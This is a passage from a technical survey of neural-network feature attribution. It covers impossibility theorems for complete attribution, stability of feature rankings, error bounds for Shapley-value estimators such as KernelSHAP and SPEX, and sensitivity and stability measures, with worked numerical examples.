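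Neural networks meet the third premise because ReLU networks of moderate size can compute any continuous piecewise linear function. However, this premise is about what networks can compute, and training may rarely produce the functions the proof uses.

### Opposite behaviour with the same score

If a network reads only one input, with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), so the score carries no information about how f behaves just above or below 1. For example, small ReLU networks can compute the valley |2x − 1|, the constant 1 and the peak 2 − |2x − 1|. All three get a score of 0, but at x = 1 the first is increasing, the second is flat and the third is decreasing.

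| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Peak | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

A user who wants a higher output should raise the input for the valley and lower it for the peak, but the score is 0 in both cases. If the user responds to a score of 0 by raising the input with probability q and otherwise lowering it, the choice is right with probability q for the valley and 1 − q for the peak. These probabilities add up to 1, as they do for a coin flip.

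In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise keep the function's behaviour near the input and change the function further away until the baseline's output produces the desired score. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. For a rule that decides between two behaviours, they take the lowest probability of a correct decision across all models with each behaviour. These two probabilities, called specificity and sensitivity, add up to at most 1 for every rule.

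The gradient at 1 is 2 for the valley, 0 for the constant and −2 for the peak, so it gives the right answer here. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a small enough δ, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. In their proof, δ depends on the network. No single δ works for a whole rich class, because a function can be flat around the input for half the range and then rise steeply, and it then has the same gradient at the input as a constant.

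### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem is about the worst model in the class, so a rule could fail for a few unusual networks and still work for nearly all trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that uncountably many pairs of models have the same score but behave differently, though an uncountable set can still have probability zero under training. They acknowledge that structure from the data or the learning algorithm might help in practice.

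They also proved a result about average performance on families of simple models. One family is f(x) = ax² − x at the input 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than 28% of these models. The proof requires the baseline values to average 0, but the published statement omits this condition. The result fails without it. For example, with a single baseline of 0.9, the signs differ for fewer than 1% of the models. The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and it is weak evidence about trained networks, whose weights do not come from such a distribution.

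The most direct evidence comes from their experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including credit approvals and wine chemistry) and three of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, using ten sampled pixels for images. For recourse, the correct answer was the direction of change that gave the higher average output. For spurious features, a feature counted as influential if varying it changed the output more than varying 80% of features did.

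They then tried to predict these answers from the scores, using 40 different thresholds. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

Part of the poor result for recourse comes from the rule that turned scores into predictions, which predicts that raising a feature will help if its score is above the threshold. For a linear model in which feature j has weight wⱼ, a complete and linear method gives the score wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), whose sign depends on whether the feature is above or below its baseline x′ⱼ. If wⱼ is positive and the feature is below its baseline, the score is negative, so a threshold of zero wrongly predicts that raising the feature won't help.

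With an average baseline, feature values lie on both sides of it, so this rule can do little better than guessing even for a linear model. Dividing the score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ would recover the weight exactly. In the experiments, integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because xⱼ − x′ⱼ is then never negative. The theorem is unaffected, because it covers every rule, including those that use the input and baseline.

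The results for images are harder to interpret because the gradient also failed, although it should predict the effect of a small enough change to one pixel. Rounding may have contributed, since the output sometimes did not change when Bilodeau and colleagues tried changes smaller than 1% of a feature's range.

The experiments therefore don't establish how common the worst case is in trained networks. But complete scores can mislead users about small changes in ordinary situations. Suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of almost 1 and the baseline a probability of almost 0. The scores must add up to almost 1, even if no small change to any pixel affects the prediction. They correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but they don't show how small changes would affect the prediction.

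### Running the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the network on changed inputs. One run at 1.1 distinguishes the valley from the peak.

Ruling out any large response within a range is harder, because the network might respond only at points that the user did not try. This requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose that the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. Bilodeau and colleagues test random points in the range and report an effect if the output rises at any of them. If p features can each increase by up to δ and the output rises by at least ε somewhere, they state that n runs detect this with probability

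1 − [1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ]ⁿ.

The paper's example is a watermark of ten pixels, with L = 1, pixel changes of up to 0.05 and an output change of 0.01. The calculated detection probability is above 90% with about 20,000 runs.

This formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the output rises only in a corner of the range. The region that reveals the effect is then 2ᵖ times smaller, so ten pixels require about 22 million random runs. An evenly spaced grid detects any such effect with certainty in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, because three values per pixel come within 0.01 of every possible value.

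The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of pixels. One pixel needs three runs, and 20 pixels need about 3.5 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method that relies only on queries can avoid this growth without further assumptions. The number of runs also depends on L, which the user has to know. If L is 10 instead of 1, the grid for ten pixels needs about 10¹⁴ runs.

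Many practical questions are much narrower. For example, a doctor needs only two runs of the network to find out whether replacing a watermark with a particular patch of background changes the diagnosis.

### Other properties that conflict with completeness

Complete attribution methods can't be repaired by adding the axiom that an input with no effect anywhere near its current value should get a score of 0. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that no complete method can satisfy it. Suppose the output is 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, and x₁ is −5 at the baseline and 5 at the input being explained. No input affects the output near x₁ = 5, so every score would have to be 0, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs.

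Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved a related result for piecewise linear networks. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and in each region f(x) = w·x + b for some weights w and bias b. They call a method weakly dependent on the input if its scores in each region depend only on that region's w and b, as the gradient does. A complete method cannot have this property, because the sum of its scores would stay the same across a region while the output changed.

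For example, let f = x₂ + ReLU(2x₁ − 1), with baseline (0,0). Every complete and linear method gives x₁ the score ReLU(2x₁ − 1) and x₂ the score x₂ when both are positive.

| Input | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¾, ¾) | 2 | 1 | ½ | ¾ |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The output is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points, but by score x₂ ranks above x₁ at the first point, ties with it at the second, and ranks below it at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this kind of result counter-intuitive. It occurs because the scores measure how much each input contributes to the output's rise from the baseline, and x₁ contributes nothing until it passes ½.

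Their theorem uses a broader definition of completeness, which requires only that some formula can compute the output, or its difference from the baseline's output, using the scores and the inputs. With D inputs, each region has D weights and a bias, but an explanation has only D scores. The proof concludes that two different sets of parameters must share the same scores, so no formula can compute the right output for both sets. The scores must share values in this way only if they vary continuously with the parameters, a condition the paper does not state. Without it, a method could pack two numbers into one score by interleaving their digits.

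Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions. If the network has no biases, the gradient is enough to recover the output. If the input and baseline lie in the same region, the gradient is enough to recover the difference between their outputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring the biases as well. Where x₁ is above ½, the example equals 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The slopes 2 and 1 and the bias term −1 are constant throughout this region, and together with the input they determine the output. A deep network has very many bias terms, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single heat map, called FullGrad. In their test, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed an image classifier's output less than blacking out the pixels that any of four other methods scored lowest. But the combined map again has only one score per pixel, and they acknowledge that it cannot have both properties.

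Some incompatibilities matter less because one of the properties is undesirable. Taimeskhanov and Garreau define strong symmetry to require that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes f, even when their values differ. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (3,1) with a zero baseline, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) require scores of 3 and 1, but strong symmetry and completeness together require 2 and 2. The first answer is better because input 1 contributes 3 of the total of 4.

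The Shapley value's symmetry axiom avoids this conflict because it applies only to parts with the same effect on v, and here v({1}) = 3 but v({2}) = 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use such contradictions to argue for abandoning every axiom except linearity, but this one is only a reason to prefer the weaker symmetry axiom.

### One ranking for many models

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider feature rankings that have to hold for every model a training procedure might produce. Suppose again that feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1. One model outputs feature 1 and another outputs feature 2. They make the same predictions on all the data, but feature 1 matters more in the first model and feature 2 in the second, so no single ranking describes both.

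Caraker and colleagues call a ranking of features faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score, stable if the same ranking applies to all models, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that scores add up to a given total. They prove that if two models order a pair of features in opposite ways, no ranking can have all three properties.

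By these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. A ranking faithful to the first model places feature 1 above feature 2, and a ranking faithful to the second does the reverse, but stability requires the same ranking for both. A tie is faithful to neither model. Giving up completeness therefore solves the problem only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, in which a ranking may leave features tied but must never reverse a model's order.

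Caraker and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, and writing it exposed two inconsistencies that informal review had missed. The central theorem assumes only that the models disagree and uses none of the axioms. The axioms support further results, such as how unevenly boosted decision trees divide credit between correlated features. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises, but only experiments can show whether trained models meet those premises.

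In their experiments, models often disagreed about the order of features. They trained 20 small neural networks on a table of breast cancer measurements with 30 features, and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. Estimation error in SHAP explains little of this. When they recalculated the scores of one fixed network 20 times, only 47 pairs changed order that often.

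The figure of 380 may still be too high, because the data split also varied between models. For boosted trees, using the same split for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

Correlation between features does not by itself make their ranking unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 consumer loans, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, one with a correlation of 0.86, and none of the pairs had an unstable ranking. In each pair, one feature was clearly more important than the other.

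The theorem does not restrict explanations of one fixed network. Ranking that network's features by their scores is faithful and complete, and the ranking does not need to match those of networks that are not in use. Caraker and colleagues describe some audits for discrimination as coin flips because retraining could reverse the order of two correlated features. Such reversals are a problem for conclusions about the data or the training procedure, such as which measurement best predicts cancer, but not for an audit of the deployed model, which concerns that model alone.

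To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues average the scores of many models and treat features with similar averages as tied. They tested this on the breast cancer data with boosted trees and the two most unstable features, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei. The order of the two features changed in 45% of comparisons between single models, 45% between averages of ten, 30% between averages of 25 and none between averages of 50. The last result was probably guaranteed, because they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would be the same. A stable average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the deployed model may still rank the features differently.

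## Error bounds for estimated Shapley values

Caraker and colleagues found that some pairs of features changed order when they recalculated the SHAP scores, even for one fixed network. The scores varied because SHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of masks. An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, or about 10¹⁵ runs of the network for 50 regions. Separate guarantees limit how far the estimates are from the exact Shapley values of v.

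### Averaging over random orders

A part's Shapley value is its average gain over all orders in which the parts could be added. Permutation sampling averages over M randomly drawn orders instead. Each order gives one gain for each of the n parts and takes n − 1 new runs of the network, since v(∅) and v(all) are the same for every order.

If the output lies between 0 and 1, every gain lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, then gives

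P(error of one score ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−Mε²/2).

Estimating one score to within 0.01 with 95% probability takes M = 2 · ln(40)/0.01², or about 74,000 orders. To get the same guarantee for all 50 regions at once, each score's failure probability is limited to 0.1%. That raises M to about 152,000 and the number of runs to 7.4 million. With up to 21 regions, an exact calculation takes fewer runs than this bound requires.

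An error of 0.01 can still be large. If 50 scores add up to 1, their average is 0.02, so the guarantee allows an error of half the average score. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation in the gains, while an empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variation. If each region's gains have a standard deviation of 0.05, the Bernstein bound shows that about 5,400 orders, or 260,000 runs, are enough for an error of 0.01. Neither bound requires assumptions about how the parts interact.

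### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP, the most widely used estimator, treats the problem as a regression. The Shapley values are the scores φᵢ that minimise

Σ w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]², with w(S) = 1/C(n−2, |S|−1),

provided that the scores add up to v(all) − v(∅). The outer sum runs over all sets except the empty and the full one, the inner sum runs over the parts in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In other words, the Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v under these weights. In the three-input example all six weights are equal, and the Shapley values (1, ½, ½) predict 1½ for {1,2}, where v is 1. They miss four of the six sets by ½.

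KernelSHAP solves the same regression with a random sample of sets. Each run of the network helps estimate all n scores, while in permutation sampling it helps estimate at most two. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that if v is additive, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different sets to determine the scores.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how the sets are drawn. A set's leverage score measures how strongly its value can influence the regression. Here it equals 1/C(n, |S|), so their method, Leverage SHAP, gives every set size the same total probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, a sample of O(n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) sets gives estimates φ̃ with

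‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. This γ is unrelated to the submodularity ratio. It is the weighted squared error of the best additive fit, divided by the weighted squared size of what the fit adds to an equal split among the parts. It is 0 for an additive response and grows as the response departs from additivity. In the three-input example γ is 3, because the scores (1, ½, ½) are not far from an equal split and the fit's errors are large by comparison.

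The values of γ that Musco and Witter report come from boosted-tree models with 4 to 12 features, so they don't show how large γ is for neural networks. Measuring γ exactly takes all 2ⁿ runs. That is practical for an image cut into 14 regions (16,384 runs), but the same runs also give the exact Shapley values, so there is no need to estimate them.

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP itself. They acknowledge that users cannot calculate the quantities in these bounds, and suggest a heuristic instead. The error shrinks roughly like 1/√m with m runs, so a user can compare an estimate from few runs with one from many more.

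If the network's output is bounded, the error can be bounded without knowing γ. Musco and Witter's argument also limits the squared error ‖φ̃ − φ‖² directly, to ε/(n − 1) times the weighted squared error of the best additive fit. For outputs between 0 and 1 and 50 regions, this limit is at most about 9ε for any network. However, the O in the sample size still leaves a constant unspecified. *Adalina* (2026) gives explicit constants for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. For 50 regions and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, its bound is a little over a million runs.

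The bound in *Adalina* is nine times larger for the same estimator with leverage sampling, but the factor comes from a loose inequality in the proof. In experiments on tree models, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that leverage sampling was usually more accurate than KernelSHAP's own weights. They left open which is better for neural networks. These worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to choosing an estimator.

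### Why pairs of masks help

SHAP's software pairs each set it draws with its complement, which greatly reduces the error. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) explained why in *PolySHAP*. They replaced the additive approximation with a polynomial that includes interactions, and calculated the polynomial's Shapley values. They proved that KernelSHAP with paired sets gives exactly the same estimates as using a polynomial that includes every interaction between two parts.

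The two-sided score F(S) = v(S) + v(all) − v(all without S) makes this easy to see. When the regression contains both a set and its complement, minimising their two squared errors is equivalent, up to a constant, to fitting an additive function to half of F. Interactions between two parts cancel in F. In the three-input example, F is additive with contributions of 2, 1 and 1, so two suitable pairs of sets are enough to recover the Shapley values (1, ½, ½) exactly, even though v is not additive.

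Adding interactions among three parts reduced the error further. This version had the lowest error on five tabular datasets, but the number of runs required grows quickly with the number of parts. With 50 regions, the polynomial has 20,875 terms, and fitting it takes more runs than that. On problems with 60 or more parts, Fumagalli and colleagues could include only a few of these interactions, and the improvement was modest.

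Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simpler function g to v, calculate the Shapley values of g exactly, and add estimates of the Shapley values of v − g obtained by sampling. If they fit g on one part of the sample and estimate the difference on another, the result is unbiased for any g, although a poor fit makes it noisier.

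With boosted trees as g, the average error across eight datasets was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that this method had an advantage on tabular data in their own comparison, because the models being explained were also tree-based.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

A long text has too many parts for a polynomial with all interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume instead that only a few interactions matter, without assuming which. They write

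v(S) = Σ c(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|,

with one coefficient c(T) for each of the 2ⁿ sets T. If most coefficients are close to 0, an algorithm adapted from error-correcting codes can find the large ones without trying every set. An example is the phrase "never fails", which makes a film review more positive although each word alone sounds negative. SPEX handles about 1,000 parts, but needs roughly 20,000 runs for an input with 100.

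Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity, a hierarchy among the largest coefficients. In 20 examples of sentiment analysis and image captioning, when they removed one part from a set with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees learn this kind of hierarchy well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from them.

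Both papers measure the fit by R², the share of the output's variance over random masks that the approximation explains. In those 20 examples, Butler and colleagues added masks until SPEX reached an R² above 0.9, so a sparse approximation can describe most of how the two models tested, DistilBERT and CLIP, respond to masking. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full tree-based fit. Across four datasets, which also included question answering with Llama models, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a sparse linear model.

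SHAP scores had an R² below 0 on such tasks, so they predicted masked outputs worse than a constant would. Even exact Shapley values, which have no estimation error, can have a negative R². If a network outputs 1 only when all ten parts are present, each part's exact Shapley value is 0.1. The scores then predict 0.5 when five parts are present, although the output is 0, and R² is about −280.

The same network is difficult for SPEX because the network's response has 1,024 coefficients of equal size. Kang and colleagues say that their method can fail when the response is not sparse. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees also did worse on functions that were sparse but not hierarchical.

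A high R² on random masks doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. If each word of a 400-word review is kept with probability 1/2, nearly all masks keep between 170 and 230 words, whereas the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. An approximation can therefore have an R² close to 1 and miss a jump in the model's output that occurs only when at least 90% of the words are visible. Comparing the approximation's prediction for the full text with the model's actual output would reveal such a jump.

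### When are interactions provably sparse?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network encodes relatively few interactions under three conditions:

- The high-order derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are all zero.
- The network works on partly masked inputs and is more confident when less of the input is masked.
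- Its confidence does not fall much when parts are masked.

Quanshi Zhang's group, which includes Ren and Gao, works with interactions that each contribute only when all the parts in a set are present. These resemble the pieces u_S in the proof that the Shapley value is unique. The network that needs all ten parts has one interaction in this form instead of 1,024 coefficients, so whether a response is sparse depends on how one writes it.

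Ren and colleagues call their conditions quite common, but the condition on derivatives is hard to apply to ReLU networks. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) is an interaction among ten inputs. All its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the interaction comes from the kink, where they don't all exist. To rule out such interactions, the condition must also exclude kinks, and then a ReLU network satisfies it only if it is linear in the relevant region.

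The condition on confidence is doubtful for individual masks. As the greedy searches showed, revealing one more region of an image can lower the response sharply, especially if the network misclassifies the image. The response might still rise on average over all masks of the same size. A user can measure that average, and how quickly confidence falls, with a few hundred runs per image.

### Exact values are hard to compute

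No efficient algorithm is likely to replace these estimates with exact values for arbitrary networks, even if the features are independent. Let f be a small ReLU network that outputs 1 if its input satisfies a given logical formula and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent fair bits and v(S) averages f over the features not in S. By completeness, the Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the fraction of all inputs that satisfy the formula. An algorithm that computed the Shapley values quickly could therefore be used to count the formula's solutions quickly. Counting them is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless P = NP.

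With a fixed baseline, v(∅) takes only one run, but the problem is still hard. Let the baseline be all zeros and the input all ones. Add an input z and k further inputs, and let the network output 1 only if all of these are present and the original n inputs satisfy the formula. The Shapley value of z is then

Σ Nₛ · (s + k)! · (n − s)! / (n + k + 1)!,

where Nₛ is the number of solutions with s ones and the sum runs from s = 0 to n. Calculating this score for k = 0, 1, …, n gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every Nₛ.

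The score of z is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 50% of the true score would therefore show whether a solution exists, so guaranteeing relative accuracy is infeasible too. Musco and Witter's bound doesn't contradict this, because γ can be enormous for such networks. An absolute error of 0.01 is achievable because the true score may be far below 0.01, in which case 0 is an acceptable estimate.

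### The right number for the wrong question

All of these bounds limit the distance between the estimate and the exact Shapley value for the chosen value function v. They don't show that v represents missing information sensibly, and more samples cannot correct a poor choice of v. Fumagalli and colleagues, for example, filled in missing parts from a baseline when they tested their method on image and text models, so their reported errors are distances from the exact values for that baseline.

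The Shapley value averages mostly over masked inputs, which are often unlike anything in the training data. Because it weights all set sizes equally, about half of a region's score comes from inputs with at least half of the image missing. Picard and colleagues found a similar problem with insertion curves.

The earlier model f = x₁ never reads feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1. The model f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output on every realistic input, where x₁ = x₂, so the two models cannot be distinguished using any amount of such data. To show how large the effect can be, the table gives the exact Shapley values of features 1 and 2 for the input (1,1).

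| How v fills in missing features | f = x₁ | f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| From the fixed baseline (0,0) | 1 and 0 | 101 and −100 |
| From random examples, independently of the features shown | ½ and 0 | 50½ and −50 |
| From examples that agree with the features shown | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

In the first two rows, the second model's scores depend almost entirely on inputs such as (1,0), which never occur. Training doesn't determine the model's output on these inputs, so retraining could change the scores completely without changing any prediction on realistic inputs. The last row uses conditional filling-in, so v uses only realistic inputs and the two models get the same scores.

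However, conditional filling-in changes what the Shapley values measure. It gives credit to features that the model never uses, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data. It also hides the second model's extreme sensitivity to mismatched inputs, which matters if a sensor can fail or an attacker can change one feature. For images and text, conditional filling-in requires a generative model, and the sampling bounds do not cover that model's errors.

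### Which premises need checking

Independent draws are safe to assume because the user's software controls them. The user should fix the number of draws in advance, since stopping as soon as the scores look settled invalidates the bounds given here. A bounded output is just as safe to assume if v is a probability, but some tools explain other quantities. For Llama, Butler and colleagues used perplexity, which has no fixed upper limit and rises as the model assigns lower probability to its original answer. The calculation with 7.4 million runs does not apply to such outputs unless the user caps them at a chosen value, which changes v.

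Near-additivity, sparsity and hierarchy are assumptions about the network. Users can test an approximation on new masks, but these should cover all set sizes, including sets with almost everything visible. Such testing is less critical for the method of Witter and colleagues, because its unbiased version does not need an accurate approximation.

Sampling bounds hold whether or not the network behaves sensibly on masked inputs, so its behavior on them needs a separate check. A user can repeat the calculation with another plausible way of filling in the missing parts. If the scores change by more than the sampling error, the difference comes from the choice of value function v, and the user has to decide which version answers their question.

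## Sensitivity and stability

Even exact scores can miss a feature that matters, or change abruptly when the input barely moves. The literature uses the word "sensitivity" for three different properties connected with these problems:

- The sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature that alone makes the output differ from the baseline's.
- Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n features to add up to the fall in the output when a user deletes those features.
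- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a given distance. It measures instability, so low values are better.

### The sensitivity axiom

Under the sensitivity axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, a feature must get a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs between the input and the baseline and the two have different outputs. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because every other feature equals its baseline value and so gets a score of 0. By completeness, the remaining feature gets the whole difference in output.

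The plain gradient violates the axiom wherever the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU, also violates it.

The axiom is a weak requirement because it applies only when the input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature, which is rare. A photograph, for example, differs from a black baseline in nearly every pixel. In the earlier example of two features that cancel when combined, both have a Shapley value of 0, although deleting either one changes the output. This doesn't violate the axiom, because the input differs from the baseline in both features.

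### Sensitivity-n

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a requirement for sets of features. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ φᵢ = v(all) − v(all without S),

where the sum runs over the features in S. Here n is the number of deleted features. If S contains every feature, this is completeness. Occlusion, which scores each feature by the fall in output when that feature alone is missing, satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction.

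In the three-input example, the occlusion scores are (1, 0, 1) and the Shapley values are (1, ½, ½).

| Deleted inputs | Fall in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| {3} | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | 1½ |
| {1,3} | 1 | 2 | 1½ |
| {2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting input 2 alone does not change the output, but its Shapley value is ½. The occlusion scores correctly predict the effect of deleting any one input, but are wrong for two of the three pairs. Only the scores (1, 1, 0) correctly predict the effect of deleting each pair, and they are wrong when input 2 or input 3 is deleted alone. The Shapley values are the average of these two sets of scores.

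Ancona and colleagues state that occlusion, integrated gradients and three related methods all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A single score per feature cannot describe how features interact.

Some of these methods don't need linearity. For f = x₁² + x₂² and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁² and x₂², which correctly give the effect of every deletion. Being correct for all sets together only requires v to be additive. The theorem needs linearity because it also covers gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input's value and would give 2x₁² and 2x₂².

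Ancona and colleagues tested how far real networks depart from this ideal by deleting random sets of features and correlating the sum of their scores with the change in output. They used 100 sets of each size, from one feature to about 80% of them, and averaged over a thousand inputs per dataset. In a very shallow network that classified film reviews, each word's contribution depended little on the other words. The correlation was close to its maximum for almost every set size, and all the methods agreed.

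The methods differed on the other networks. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as the feature sets grew, though it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple models. Integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many features. On the image classifier Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often failed to predict even whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

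A high correlation does not establish sensitivity-n, because it ignores scale: scores that are all ten times too large have the same correlation as correct ones. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured the error itself. Their infidelity is the average of

[I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

over random changes I to the input. The scores φ here are per unit of change, so I · φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts.

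Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on which changes to the input a user cares about. If the only change replaces the whole input with the baseline, any explanation that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of zero. If the changes delete sets of features, weighted as in the Shapley regression, the Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity. When the changes deleted square patches from images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues measured an infidelity of 1.88 for integrated gradients, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for scores chosen to minimise it.

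They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. Sixteen participants saw explanations of two classifiers, one relying on a picture and the other on its caption, and had to work out which was which. They were right 88% of the time with the scores that minimised infidelity and about half the time with gradients or integrated gradients. But those scores came from perturbing exactly the two halves of the image that participants had to choose between, an advantage the method would rarely have in practice.

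### When the input moves slightly

Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity at an input x as

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r,

where the user chooses the radius r. They estimate it by trying random inputs y. This gives a lower bound, since the random inputs may miss the worst one.

Integrated gradients can jump even when the output barely changes. In the three-input example with x₂ = x₃ = 1, this happens as x₁ moves from just below 1 to just above it.

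| x₁ | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.99 | (0.49, 1, 0.50) | (0.99, 0.505, 0.495) |
| 1.01 | 2.02 | (1.52, 0, 0.50) | (1.02, 0.5, 0.5) |

On the straight path from the baseline, x₂ stays larger than x₁ in the first row and smaller in the second. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is therefore nonzero only for input 2 in the first row and only for input 1 in the second. The jump is this large even for a tiny move, as long as the move crosses x₁ = x₂.

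The Shapley values hardly change. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, so its output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. When x moves by a distance d, every masked version of x moves by at most d, because the masked parts keep their baseline values. Each v(S) then changes by at most Ld. A gain is the difference between two such values, so it changes by at most 2Ld, and so does a Shapley value, which is a weighted average of gains. In the example, L is √5 and the bound for a move of 0.02 is about 0.09, while the largest actual change is 0.03.

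### Lipschitz constants of trained networks

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so the bound always holds for baseline Shapley values. Its usefulness depends on the size of L, which Jin and colleagues describe as often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a simple upper limit on L, but this limit grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the limit is about a million.

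The bound is uninformative long before that. If the output is a probability, every gain lies between −1 and 1, so no Shapley value can change by more than 2. The bound 2Ld improves on this limit only if Ld is below 1.

Adversarial examples, inputs altered almost invisibly to change a prediction, show that this condition fails for many ordinary classifiers. If an alteration of size d lowers a class probability from 0.99 to 0.01, then Ld is at least 0.98 and the bound is at least 1.96. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at any distance where such an example exists.

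Part of the instability is unavoidable. If the scores are complete, their sum must fall by 0.98 when the output does, so no complete method can give stable explanations of a network whose output is unstable.

### Averaging over noise

Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for gradients, reduces its max-sensitivity. Moving the input moves all the noisy copies, so the average explanation changes by no more than the individual explanations do on average. In the three-input example, suppose we add noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to x₁ before applying integrated gradients. As x₁ goes from 0.99 to 1.01, input 2's average score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 instead of from 1 to 0.

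At (1,1,1), the averaged scores are about (1.03, ½, ½). They add up to 2.025, the average output of the noisy copies, rather than to 2. Sarpong and Commey therefore see the real conflict as one between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, not between fidelity and stability.

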